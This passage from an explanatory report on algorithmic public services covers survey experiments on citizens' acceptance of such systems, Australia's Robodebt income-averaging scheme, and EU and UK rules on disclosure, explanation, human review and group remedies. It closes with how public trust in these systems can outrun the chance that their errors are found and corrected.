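If a jump from 10% to 90% barely affects support, one might conclude that people do not care whether public-sector software works. The German finding mentioned earlier, that people will give up transparency for greater effectiveness, points the other way. To obtain it, König and colleagues, in *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens' perception*, showed respondents two designs for a burglary-prediction algorithm and asked them to choose one, or neither. Each person did this ten times. The designs differed in four ways:

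- how many of every 100 burglaries they predicted (5, 10 or 15);
- whether nobody outside the software company understood how the algorithm worked, the police did, or independent experts had tested it;
- whether the developers had left stakeholders out, asked for their opinions or asked for their consent;
- whether the algorithm cost each household €6, €12 or €18 a year.

From the choices, the researchers estimated how many points each feature added to a design's overall score. In the usual model for such experiments, the chance that someone who picks one of two designs picks the first is

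chance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(second score − first score)).

Each extra burglary predicted per 100 raised a design's score by about 0.15. A design that predicted 15 would score 0.75 more than an otherwise identical one that predicted 10, and about 68% of people who picked one of the two would pick it. Letting the police see how the algorithm worked raised the score as much as predicting 4.5 more burglaries per 100. Testing by independent experts raised it no more than that, although it is a much more demanding check. Asking stakeholders for their consent raised the score no more than asking for their opinions.

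König and colleagues conclude that citizens are unlikely to demand accountable algorithms. They describe the performance gains that people accepted in return for giving up transparency as small, which is debatable. An algorithm that predicts 10 burglaries in 100 would have to predict 14.5 to make up for the lost transparency, an improvement of almost half. In a second experiment, with algorithms that caught 85 to 95% of cases, people wanted an improvement of more than six percentage points. For skin cancer, going from 85% to 91% would cut missed cancers from 15 in 100 to 9. People who want that much in return for giving up transparency value it a fair amount, even if they value detection more.

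The two German results still seem to conflict, since a difference of five percentage points swayed people in one while a difference of eighty hardly moved them in the other. This is even stranger because the same respondents probably produced both results. The second choice experiment and the survey by Wenzelburger and colleagues have the same sample size, panel company, subjects and performance levels, and the two papers have the same authors. Respondents in the survey also compared various designs before they gave their general opinion.

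A plausible interpretation is that performance matters much more when people can compare options than when they see only one level of it. People can easily see that 15% is better than 10%, but few know whether 10% is dismal or impressive without a comparison. Each respondent saw either only poor algorithms or only excellent ones, so nobody in the first group knew that other respondents were offered 90%. König and colleagues noticed something similar in respondents' choices, where people who saw only weak algorithms were no more inclined to reject them all than people who saw only strong ones.

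Neither paper tested this interpretation directly, and others are possible. The final questions were about algorithms in policing or medicine generally, and a sensible respondent might not base her answer on a few invented examples. Many respondents also hurried through the introduction. In the first choice experiment, some people were given a benchmark, that a human expert predicts only 2.1% of burglaries. It made no difference to their choices, but they may not have needed it because they already had two designs to compare.

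If the interpretation is right, people will learn little from a single impressive figure. A Boston resident who reads that new signal timings cut delay by 13.5% cannot tell whether another plan would have cut it by 20%, or how either would change her wait at the crossing. She could form a much better opinion by seeing two plans side by side, with the average delay for drivers, bus passengers and pedestrians under each.

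### Accuracy, cost and appeals

The British permit experiment, run in December 2019, also asked respondents to choose between two systems, and performance again strongly affected their choices. Every system used an algorithm, and respondents could not reject both. The figures below show, in percentage points, how changing one feature affected the chance that people chose a system while the other features varied at random.

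| Change in the system | Work visa | Parking permit by location | Parking permit by need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of 99% instead of 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Cost of £100 instead of £10 per application | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| No appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| No information about the algorithm on request | −3 | −5 | −3 |
| An official makes 75% of the decision instead of none | +4 | +3 | +1 |

Removing the option to appeal put people off about as much as cutting accuracy from 90% to 80% for visas, and slightly more than cutting it from 99% to 80% for parking permits allocated by need. Involving an official in the decision made little difference by comparison. Horvath and colleagues had expected people to be more forgiving of an inaccurate or opaque system if an official took a larger part, but found little evidence of this.

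These respondents cared more about being able to challenge a wrong decision than about who had made it, a finding useful to public bodies that offer human oversight as their main reassurance. But they were choosing among systems for named applicants, where an appeal has an obvious use. The experiment did not include a right to challenge the weights, which is the nearest equivalent for a general service such as traffic signals.

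### People who depend on the service

Most people in these studies were judging a service they might never use. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) examined whether users think differently. They asked 3,249 people in the United States and the United Kingdom whether a public servant or an AI program should handle a welfare claim if the program was faster but wrongly rejected more people. Answers ran from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI).

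For each week saved, people accepted an average of 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections in the first American sample and 5 points more in the British sample. Current claimants were less willing than others to let AI decide, by an average of 5.9 points on the 100-point scale in the United States and 5.7 in the United Kingdom.

The researchers also asked some participants to answer as they thought the other group would. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to let AI decide, by 6.4 points in the United States and 4.2 in the United Kingdom, even though British participants earned a small bonus for each accurate guess. Past experience of other benefits, knowing a claimant or expecting to claim soon did not measurably improve their guesses. British claimants guessed non-claimants' answers almost exactly, while American claimants were off by an average of nearly five points.

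In a third experiment, 800 Americans chose between two AI programs that differed in speed and accuracy. Claimants gave speed only about half as much weight as non-claimants did, but both groups gave accuracy similar weight. When non-claimants tried to choose as claimants would, they overestimated how much both factors mattered to claimants. Claimants may care about something the experiment left out, such as being able to explain an unusual case to a person.

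Offering an appeal did not close the gap. When the researchers told some of the British participants that claimants could appeal to a public servant, those participants believed it, but their preferences did not change significantly. The Max Planck Society, the organisation behind the study, says in its summary *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) that the appeal slightly increased trust, which is more than the paper supports.

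This seems at odds with the permit experiment, in which appeals mattered a great deal. The difference may again come from what people could compare. Permit respondents saw systems with and without an appeal side by side. In the benefits study, each participant either had an appeal throughout or never heard of one, while speed and accuracy changed from one question to the next and had large effects. Claimants may also expect an appeal to be slow and stressful even when they believe it exists.

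Bad experiences with officials can turn people against automated decisions or towards them. In the OECD survey, 40% of people who felt they might face discrimination were not confident about any of the six expectations, compared with 35% of all respondents. But Wenzelburger and colleagues cite research by Miller and Keiser in which people who had experienced discrimination preferred automated decisions because they expected them to be fairer. These findings are compatible, since a person can doubt that the government will use AI fairly and still prefer it to an official who treated them badly.

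### Whose opinion an average records

Mengchen Dong, who led the benefits study, calls the idea that the average opinion represents everyone concerned "a dangerous assumption" in policy-making. Suppose that 80% of a population does not claim benefits and gives AI decisions an average score of 52, while the 20% who do claim give them 46. That gap is about the size that Dong and colleagues measured. The overall average is 50.8, slightly in favour of the AI, so a minister could truthfully announce that the public leans towards automation even though the people whose claims the software would decide lean against it.

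The average also combines people with very different stakes. Claimants who accept a higher rate of wrongful rejection in return for speed are risking their own rent, while non-claimants who accept it are mostly risking someone else's. Asking non-claimants to imagine themselves as claimants is not a reliable remedy, since they did this poorly even when they had a financial incentive to do it well.

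The same could happen with any of the optimisers described earlier. In a city where most adults drive, a poll on signal timing would mainly record drivers' views of how long pedestrians should wait. In a poll on overbooking, most respondents would be patients who never miss an appointment, and in the four-patient clinic they are the ones who never share a slot.

Claimants and pedestrians should not necessarily have a veto, because taxpayers pay for benefits and may need them oneday, and drivers use the junction too. But a favourable average cannot replace the agreement of the people most affected. A public body that wants to know what they think has to ask them and report their answers separately. Even then, it will have learned their opinion of a proposal but not obtained their authorisation.

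The gap was a modest six points in a hundred. The two groups overlapped a great deal, and for some combinations of speed and accuracy they hardly differed. A designer who assumed that every claimant wanted a human caseworker would make the same kind of mistake as one who relied on the national average.

### Hypothetical choices and missing services

Participants in these experiments judged imaginary systems whose decisions could not affect them. The short descriptions they read included error rates, which real agencies seldom publish. König and colleagues accept that people may care more about transparency once an algorithm has harmed them. In the permit experiment, respondents also could not refuse both systems, so the results can show which features people prefer but not how many would accept an algorithm at all.

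None of the experiments dealt with traffic signals, thermostats or appointment slots. The nearest evidence is the American survey on traffic cameras, which covered sensors and privacy but not who waits. This is a serious gap because an optimiser can perform well overall without benefiting everyone equally. An accuracy of 99% sounds good for any applicant, but a plan that cuts total delay may do so by making pedestrians wait longer. People who choose the more effective algorithm in a burglary experiment might choose differently if they knew which group they belonged to, or if a slightly less effective plan shared the waiting more evenly.

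Much of the evidence also predates the AI systems that more than a billion people now use, so respondents had not used them when they pictured an "algorithm". The British permit data date from 2019, the German researchers submitted their survey paper in October 2021, and the first two benefits studies took place in 2022. The Swiss results suggest that levels of acceptance from those years are a poor guide to today's. Differences between groups may last longer. In the third benefits experiment, which dates from December 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared, non-claimants still misjudged what claimants wanted.

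## How an automated service is held to account, and where this fails

To answer properly for an automated decision that harms someone, a public body has to disclose that software made the decision, explain how, and have a member of staff review it. The person affected needs a way to challenge the decision. If the challenge succeeds, the body has to put the harm right, and somebody responsible has to face consequences. Most of the law on automated decisions is designed for one person who has received one bad decision. Australia's Robodebt scheme produced hundreds of thousands of them and failed at every one of these steps, even though its software did little more than divide annual income by 26 to estimate fortnightly income.

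### Robodebt's rule

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office held only employers' totals for a whole year or job. From 2015, the Department of Human Services compared these totals with the earnings people had reported to it, going back to 2010–11, to find anyone it had overpaid. If the figures did not match and the person did not supply payslips, the department divided the total by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that this "income averaging" was inaccurate and did not comply with the law.

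Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, and recipients can earn $100 before losing 50 cents for each further dollar. A woman has no work for the first half of the year and correctly claims the full benefit. She then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. She earns $26,000 over the year (13 × $2,000), an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

| | Actual earnings per fortnight | Averaged earnings | Benefit she received | Benefit due on the average |
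|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 13 fortnights | $0 | $1,000 | $500 | $50 |
| Last 13 fortnights | $2,000 | $1,000 | none | not claimed |

On the averaged figures, she should have lost (1,000 − 100) × 0.5 = $450 of her benefit each fortnight. The department would therefore demand 13 × $450 = $5,850 from her, although she owed nothing.

Income averaging is reliable only for people who earn the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the method for the Royal Commission, explains in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that many people on benefits do not work standard full-time hours. Averaging is especially unreliable for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

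In 2021 the Federal Court put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion at least, raised against about 433,000 people. The department had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The Prime Minister of Australia's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims higher, at more than 500,000. The government issuing the statement had promised the inquiry in its election campaign.

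### Disclosure

LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that the Royal Commission found the proposal officials gave Cabinet misleading, because it did not disclose the plan to use averaging to determine entitlements. The letters asking recipients to confirm their annual income did not mention averaging either. The annual figure was often correct, so a person could trigger a false debt by truthfully confirming it.

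Australia's Freedom of Information Act already requires agencies to publish the information they use to make decisions that affect the public. *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, a review by the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, tested how well agencies comply. In October 2025 the office searched the websites of 23 agencies with authority under 64 statutes to automate decisions. It checked whether an ordinary person could find out through fairly simple searches whether an agency used that authority.

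Of the 23 agencies that the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) reviewed, only four disclosed that they automated decisions, and none of the four was clear about how. Nine others mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it. The OAIC found no published policy on automated decisions at any of the agencies. News articles and other outside evidence suggested that two of the agencies that had not disclosed automating decisions were probably doing so. The OAIC did not ask the remaining 17 whether they automated decisions. They may have had nothing to disclose, so it rightly does not treat their lack of disclosure as concealment. But the public still cannot tell which of them automate decisions.

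The office recommended that agencies list the decisions they automate, with examples. The Royal Commission had already recommended that they explain the process in plain language on their websites, according to the law firm Holding Redlich. From 10 December 2026, a 2024 amendment to the Privacy Act will also require organisations to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions they automate using personal information.

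The United Kingdom and the Netherlands have tried public registers. The British one, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, dates from 2021. Each record lists the tool's owner, its purpose, its data, the human oversight and the route of appeal. In 2024 the government made records compulsory for central departments, through policy rather than statute. By January 2025 the register contained only 33 records, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee. Councils and hospital trusts, which run many of the systems that people encounter, do not have to contribute.

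The Dutch government's national register, opened in December 2022, has many more entries. But when the Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed central government in 2024, it counted 433 AI systems and found only about 5% of them in the register. Organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems. When registration is voluntary, organisations also tend to register the systems they are happy to discuss. Public bodies would have a stronger reason to register a system if they could not lawfully use it until they did.

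### Explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in significant decisions that software makes about them. The EU's Court of Justice clarified this right in 2025, in the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that people must be able to understand which of their data went into the decision and how they affected the result, and that a complex formula is not enough.

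A Robodebt letter could have met that standard in one sentence: "We divided your annual income by 26 and assumed you earned the same amount every fortnight." Anyone who had worked for only half the year would have seen the mistake.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Whoever uses the system must explain its role and the main elements of the decision (European Commission, *Article 86*). The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide one, so it fills gaps in the GDPR, as the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc explains. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation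 must be good enough for people to challenge the decision.

It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed many of its duties, but not Article 86, which took effect on 2 August 2026. However, the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. A public body could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk before then.

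### Review by a person

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a significant decision "based solely on automated processing". It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Even then, the person must have safeguards, which for contracts and consent include human intervention and a chance to contest the decision.

The word "solely" creates a loophole, because an organisation can add a clerk who approves everything and say that a person decided. The Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score is an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By contrast, under the Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act, a system can still be high-risk when a person is involved, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*.

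The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22. Since February 2026, organisations have been able to automate significant decisions on most legal grounds, though restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person affected about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and on an ordinary reading, a clerk who approves everything does not meet that standard.

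All these laws rely on a human reviewer to notice what the software got wrong. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, bills and policy documents from around the world that rely on human oversight. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, some stress that staff may overrule it, and others require meaningful human input. Green concludes that most of the research shows people cannot reliably do what any of these policies require. Reviewers often follow the software's bad recommendations, and they are often wrong when they overrule it.

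Human review can increase the number of wrong decisions. Suppose a clerk checks 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day, which gives her 2.4 minutes for each, and four of them are wrong. She catches two of the four, but also overrules 3% of the 196 correct ones, or about six. Her review raises the number of wrong decisions from four to about eight.

Green's second objection is that ineffective oversight makes flawed software look safe, so agencies buy systems they should have rejected. It also shifts blame to junior staff, a problem Madeleine Clare Elish had described in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Elish compares the nearest human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after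 the autopilot disconnected and pilots who had little practice at manual flying had to cope with an emergency. The subpostmasters whom the Post Office blamed for errors in its Horizon software were in a similar position.

However, there is evidence that human reviewers can catch a system's errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had made some risk scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. They could compare the scores with the caller's account and the family's records. The Manchester engineers who rejected Google's signal advice likewise knew things about their streets that the software did not. Human review seems to work best when reviewers have independent information, enough time and the authority to overrule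 the software.

Green also defines human oversight more narrowly than this reference does, as judgement at the moment the software produces a particular result. His criticism therefore does not apply to an engineer who reviews a month of red lights and changes the weights. He would keep human review, but proposes that before agencies use an algorithm, they justify in writing why it is suitable, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public approval. This would be slow for minor software, but Green intends it for high-stakes decisions, where a year's delay may do less harm than a bad system.

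Robodebt removed much of the useful work that staff had done. Before the scheme, staff often obtained pay records from employers when figures did not match. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find the payslips themselves, and these were sometimes more than five years old.

### Challenge

Robodebt continued for years after people had begun to win their challenges. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had advised in late 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the law. LSJ reports that the department raised the need for new legislation throughout January and February 2015. On 20 February the minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document that mentioned legislation might be needed, and agreed that officials should develop the proposal. The version that went to Cabinet left out the averaging.

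Public criticism of Robodebt was heavy by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that income averaging could not prove a debt. Other members reached the same conclusion in numerous decisions, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

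But a decision by the tribunal's first tier settled only one person's debt, and the tribunal did not publish it. The department could have appealed to the second tier, whose rulings were public, but instead it accepted its losses and kept applying the rule to everyone else. If 1% of the 433,000 people had appealed and won, nearly 429,000 would still have had their debts.

Oversight bodies did not close this gap. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, but his report did not settle whether averaging was lawful, and the Royal Commission later found that officials had misled his office. The Commission also strongly criticised the Ombudsman's and Information Commissioner's offices, according to barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). In 2018 outside lawyers advised the Department of Social Services in a draft that averaging was unlawful, but officials never had the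 draft finalised.

Legal aid lawyers finally took the question to the Federal Court in 2019, first on behalf of Madeleine Masterton. The department reduced her debt to zero, which left the court with nothing to decide. The lawyers then sued for Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had seized. This time the government conceded, and on 27 November 2019 the court declared the debt unlawful. Eight days earlier, the government had announced that it would stop raising debts from averaging alone.

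The Royal Commission recommended publishing first-tier decisions that involve significant points of law, so that it would be harder for a department to lose without the public knowing. A more direct rule would require an agency that loses on such a point to either appeal or suspend the practice for everyone.

### Redress and consequences

In 2020 the government agreed to refund the money, and in 2021 it settled a class action for a further A$112 million. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. By the Royal Commission's figures, the scheme cost about A$565 million more than it saved, even before that last payment. The Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Money could not undo the worst harm, and the Commission heard from the mothers of young men who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

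The Commission had strong investigative powers. According to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the government gave it more than 958,000 documents and 115 witnesses appeared before it. The Commission referred some people to other authorities for possible action. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct a total of 97 times, but it could not penalise those who had already left. In Bovens's terms, the government eventually faced forums that could impose real consequences, but only after the harm had occurred, and this depended partly on a change of government.

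The Commission also recommended a legal framework for automated decisions and a body with the power to monitor and audit them. In January 2026 the Information Commissioner reported that the Attorney-General's Department was still working on the subject. OAIC's *AGD consultation paper use of automated decision making by government* urges that the framework also cover contractors, since they supply many of these systems. Disputes also continue over specific tools. The Medical Republic's *Automated decision-making transparency slammed by OAIC* reports criticism of the software Australia uses to assess older people for care and disabled people for support.

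### Small losses and no decision to appeal

Robodebt victims had a letter, a sum of money to dispute and a tribunal to hear the dispute, but users of a shared service usually have none of these. If a city's signal timings add 10 seconds to each of 100,000 pedestrian crossings a day, pedestrians together lose about 278 hours daily, but no individual loses enough to justify spending an hour on a complaint form, let alone hiring a lawyer.

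The GDPR does not protect pedestrians affected by a loop that counts cars, because the loop collects no personal data about them. A thermostat programme does process personal data, but a court might not consider two degrees of extra warmth a "similarly significant" effect, except perhaps for someone who is ill. A half-hour wait at a clinic raises the same doubt.

Australian freedom of information law protects people from an unpublished rule only if they could lawfully have avoided the harm had they known the rule. This could help a claimant who would have kept her payslips if she had known, but it would do little for a pedestrian, who has to cross the road whether or not she knows the system's weights.

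Some harms are visible only in statistics, such as the racial gap of 4.5 minutes in the example based on the American clinic. A standard rule of thumb for how many observations are needed to detect such a difference is

visits needed in each group = 16 × (spread of waits ÷ difference)².

If the spread, measured as the standard deviation, is 20 minutes and the difference is 4.5 minutes, the comparison requires about 316 visits per group. A patient who came four times a year would need 79 years to make that many visits, and she would still need other people's waiting times for comparison. A hospital with 40,000 appointments on file could do the calculation in an afternoon.

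### What the EU AI Act leaves out

Article 27 of the AI Act seems designed to address harm to groups. Before public bodies and private providers of public services first use certain high-risk systems, they must set out which groups are likely to be affected, the specific risks to those groups, and what they will do if the harm occurs. They must also send the results to a regulator. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), a paper from the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticises the duty for its limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards.

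The duty in Article 27 of the Act does not cover AI used as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act lists these systems as high-risk in point 2 of Annex III, but according to the text in the European Commission's *Article 27*, the duty applies "with the exception of" systems in that area. Article 86 makes the same exception, so the people affected have no right to an explanation under it either. The 2026 amendment changed other parts of Article 27 but kept the exclusion.

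A supplier cannot bring signal software under these two articles by disputing its classification. If the software is a safety component, it falls under point 2 of Annex III, which both articles exclude. If it is not a safety component and no other heading in Annex III covers it, Annex III does not make it high-risk, and neither article applies.

The classification does matter for other duties, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples, treats AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as high-risk. AI that forecasts electricity demand is not high-risk, and neither is software that analyses traffic flow without directly changing anything. Google's Green Light leaves changes to city engineers, so it would probably not be high-risk either. One of the high-risk examples is a system that can give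 some road users priority over others, but the Commission considers only the risk of accidents, gridlock and blocked ambulances, not whether the priorities are fair.

The July amendment may remove some optimisers from that list. AI used solely for "performance optimisation" or "service efficiency", with no bearing on safety, no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A supplier could argue that separate equipment prevents conflicting green lights even if the optimiser fails, and the Commission could reply that bad timings might still trap an ambulance. In either case, Article 27 would not require anyone to assess who waits longest.

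Hospitals are in a different position because neither article excludes essential public services, which come under point 5. In its draft examples, the European Commission's *Essential Services* classifies software that ranks emergency patients or shares out limited hours of home care as high-risk. Overbooking software is harder to classify because it affects how long patients wait but does not assess whether they are entitled to treatment.

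Even where Article 27 applies, its duty does not begin until 2 December 2027, and public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make systems already in use comply. A hospital that buys an overbooking tool in early 2027 could therefore run it for more than three years before the Act's high-risk duties apply, unless the supplier significantly changes the design.

### Remedies for groups

Britain has one duty that suits shared services better. The Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to consider how their policies affect people of different ages, races and sexes, and disabled people, among others. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty because the force had never properly checked whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The ruling did not depend on proof that the software had misidentified anyone. Similarly, a council might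 have to consider how its traffic signal timings affect older and disabled pedestrians. However, the duty does not protect people merely because they are poor or have no car, and a council that properly considers the effects can comply without changing the timings.

Four remedies would help make group harms visible and open to challenge: published weights, results for each group, collective complaints and independent audits. The table shows what the first three might involve for each service.

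| Service | Rule to publish | Results to report | Who might complain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signals | Weights for pedestrians, bus passengers and drivers | Average and longest waits, by type of traveller and district | A pedestrians' or disability group |
| Thermostat programme | Longest interruption and how homes take turns | Hours without cooling per home, by district | A consumer association |
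| Outpatient clinic | Weights for patients' waiting and staff idle time | Waits and double bookings, by race, age and income | A patients' organisation |

Publishing weights takes little effort, and a supplier can do it without revealing its code. But the weights alone don't determine the result, which also depends on the traffic, the detectors and the constraints. A pedestrian weight of 5 has no effect at a crossing where the software cannot count pedestrians. Published formulas can also go unexamined. NHS Blood and Transplant had published its liver formula, but the effect on young patients attracted wide attention only in 2023.

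Reporting results by district or group addresses this, but it requires information that organisations often prefer not to collect. A hospital, for example, must record race to compare waits by race. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act allows organisations to process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases, but it expressly does not oblige users of AI systems to look for them. Averages can also hide long waits for some people, so a city should also report how many pedestrians wait longer than, say, 90 seconds.

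Some British consumer bodies can already make a "super-complaint" about a practice that harms consumers in general, and the regulator must publish a reply within 90 days. A similar power would let a pedestrians' group challenge a city's weights without finding one person with a large loss. The Robodebt class action shows that collective cases can recover money, but compensation of a few cents per crossing would be pointless, so the remedy here should be an order to reconsider the weights. Well-organised groups could use this procedure to shift waiting time onto people who have no organisation, so the reply should state who would gain from the change and who would lose.

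An independent auditor can check whether the published figures are true and test the software with different weights. The Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms in 2022 and found that only three met all its basic requirements. Its findings are influential, but it cannot order a ministry to stop using an algorithm. By contrast, Amsterdam abandoned a welfare-fraud model after its own tests found bias.

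In the EU, bodies that protect fundamental rights can request the documents the AI Act requires for a high-risk system. For traffic signals, these documents need not include an Article 27 assessment of who is harmed. A city could fill that gap in its contract by requiring the supplier to keep the necessary records and give an auditor access to them. If the auditor found any unfairness, the supplier would have to correct it by a fixed date or lose part of its fee.

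## When trust exceeds accountability

Trust exceeds accountability when people rely on a system more than they should, given how likely anyone is to find and correct its errors. This can happen even when nearly all users like the service.

Suppose a council uses software to award heating discounts to 100,000 households, and the software gives 1,000 of them less than they are due. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Of the 1,000 households, 30% notice, 20% of those complain, and half of the complaints succeed:

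households put right = 1,000 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 30.

An error therefore has a 3% chance of being corrected, and 970 households never get the money. If only the 300 households that noticed are unhappy, a survey would still find 99.7% of users satisfied. The council would also have only 30 upheld complaints from 100,000 awards, which is the same number it could have if it had made only 30 mistakes and corrected them all.

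Whether people rely on the software too much depends on what they stand to lose. Each household has a 0.97% chance of an error that nobody corrects. Most people would sensibly ignore that chance of losing a £10 discount, but few would ignore the same chance of a wrongful prosecution. A useful test is whether they would act differently if they knew the figure, for instance by checking their own award or asking for a person to decide it.

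People can be right to rely on a very accurate system even if its complaints procedure is poor, but outsiders cannot tell that it is accurate unless somebody checks for errors. An auditor who rechecked 1,000 of the council's awards, chosen at random, would expect to find about ten mistakes. If the upheld complaints were a full record of the errors, she would expect to find only one mistake in every three such audits. Traffic signals are harder to audit this way because there is no correct wait to compare with the actual one.

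### How the gap opens

People can rarely tell that software has wronged them, because they rarely know what they would have received without the error. A long wait at a clinic feels like bad luck, even when a software error caused it. People who don't notice a harm also count as satisfied users, so the errors that are hardest to notice do the least damage to a system's reputation.

Errors that affect few people are also easy to miss, especially if they keep affecting the same ones. If the council's software wronged 1,000 households chosen at random each year, about 18% of all households would have been wronged at least once after 20 years, and most people would probably know one of them. If it wronged the same 1,000 every year, the figure would stay at 1%. The other 99% could truthfully tell their neighbours that they had never had any trouble. A wronged householder who hears this from everyone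 she asks may decide that she made the mistake herself.

The German survey on policing and skin cancer suggests that people also extend their trust in an institution to the software it uses. A hospital may have earned that trust through its surgeons and nurses, but their record is not evidence that a booking tool the hospital bought last year can be trusted.

In *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, an experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands, respondents held public bodies no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by staff. But they held the body more responsible if it had developed the algorithm itself than if an outside developer had. A hospital that buys its software may therefore benefit from its good reputation and still escape some of the blame when the software goes wrong.

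A record with few known errors discourages checking. Suppose a clerk spends two minutes checking each automated decision and finds an error in one out of 500. She works nearly 17 hours for each error she finds, so her manager may move her to a busier desk. Nobody then finds the errors, so the record looks even better and checking seems even less worthwhile.

This can happen without automation bias, an undue readiness to follow a machine's advice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, found no evidence that people followed an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. The manager who moves the clerk may have no special faith in computers. She is responding to figures that leave out the errors nobody found.

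Staff who rely on a system for years can lose the skill to take over from it, as the pilots of Air France flight 447 had. An office may then discover an error and be unable to fix it. Vancouver can leave Google's signal programme on 60 days' notice, but that right is useful only while the city has engineers who can time signals themselves. This loss of skill is easy to overlook because each specialist who leaves appears in the budget as a saving.

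Public bodies can also reassure people through processes that have no power to correct mistakes. Someone who rings a helpline and gets a clear, polite explanation may think the complaints system works, even if the staff cannot change a decision. A city can truthfully announce that "a person checks every case" when that person has two minutes for each. Even a successful appeal can give false comfort, as when Robodebt claimants had their debts cancelled while the department continued to apply the rule to everyone else.

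### An experiment on benefits and risks

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how people's trust changes when they hear about problems of this kind. Their framework is principal-agent theory, which studies what happens when one party (the principal) hands a task to another (the agent) and cannot fully observe or control how the agent does it. In this case the public is the ultimate principal. The researchers identify three risks in handing government work to AI:

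- assessability: nobody can tell how the AI reaches its decisions;
- dependency: the government loses the ability to take the work back;
- contestability: citizens cannot effectively challenge a decision.

They predict a "failure by success", in which an efficient system spreads because it works well at first, and people notice only later that it has weakened democratic control.

The researchers recruited 1,201 people in the United Kingdom from an online panel and analysed the answers of 1,198. Each person read three descriptions, one each about tax returns, welfare claims and bail, and the researchers randomly chose one of five versions of each. One version described human officials doing the work, and another described AI doing it with benefits such as speed and consistency. The other three repeated the benefits and added a paragraph about one of the risks. In the dependency version for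 tax, for example, the office had laid off many of its auditors, and when the AI made systematic errors with self-employed people, nobody left had the expertise to find the cause.

After each description, people rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the government and how much they felt they were losing control over its decisions.

| Version | Trust in government | Perceived loss of control |
|---|---|---|
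| Human officials | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI with benefits and dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI with benefits but hard to contest | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI with benefits but hard to assess | 2.66 | 5.43 |

Hearing about the benefits raised both trust and the feeling of losing control. In the version with human officials, 45.4% of people answered on the "losing control" side of the scale, compared with 81.6% in the dependency version. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of those who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI. The paper also gives 45.4% as the share of people in the version with human officials who wanted more AI. The repeated number could be a mistake, but both figures are plausible given the paper's other results.

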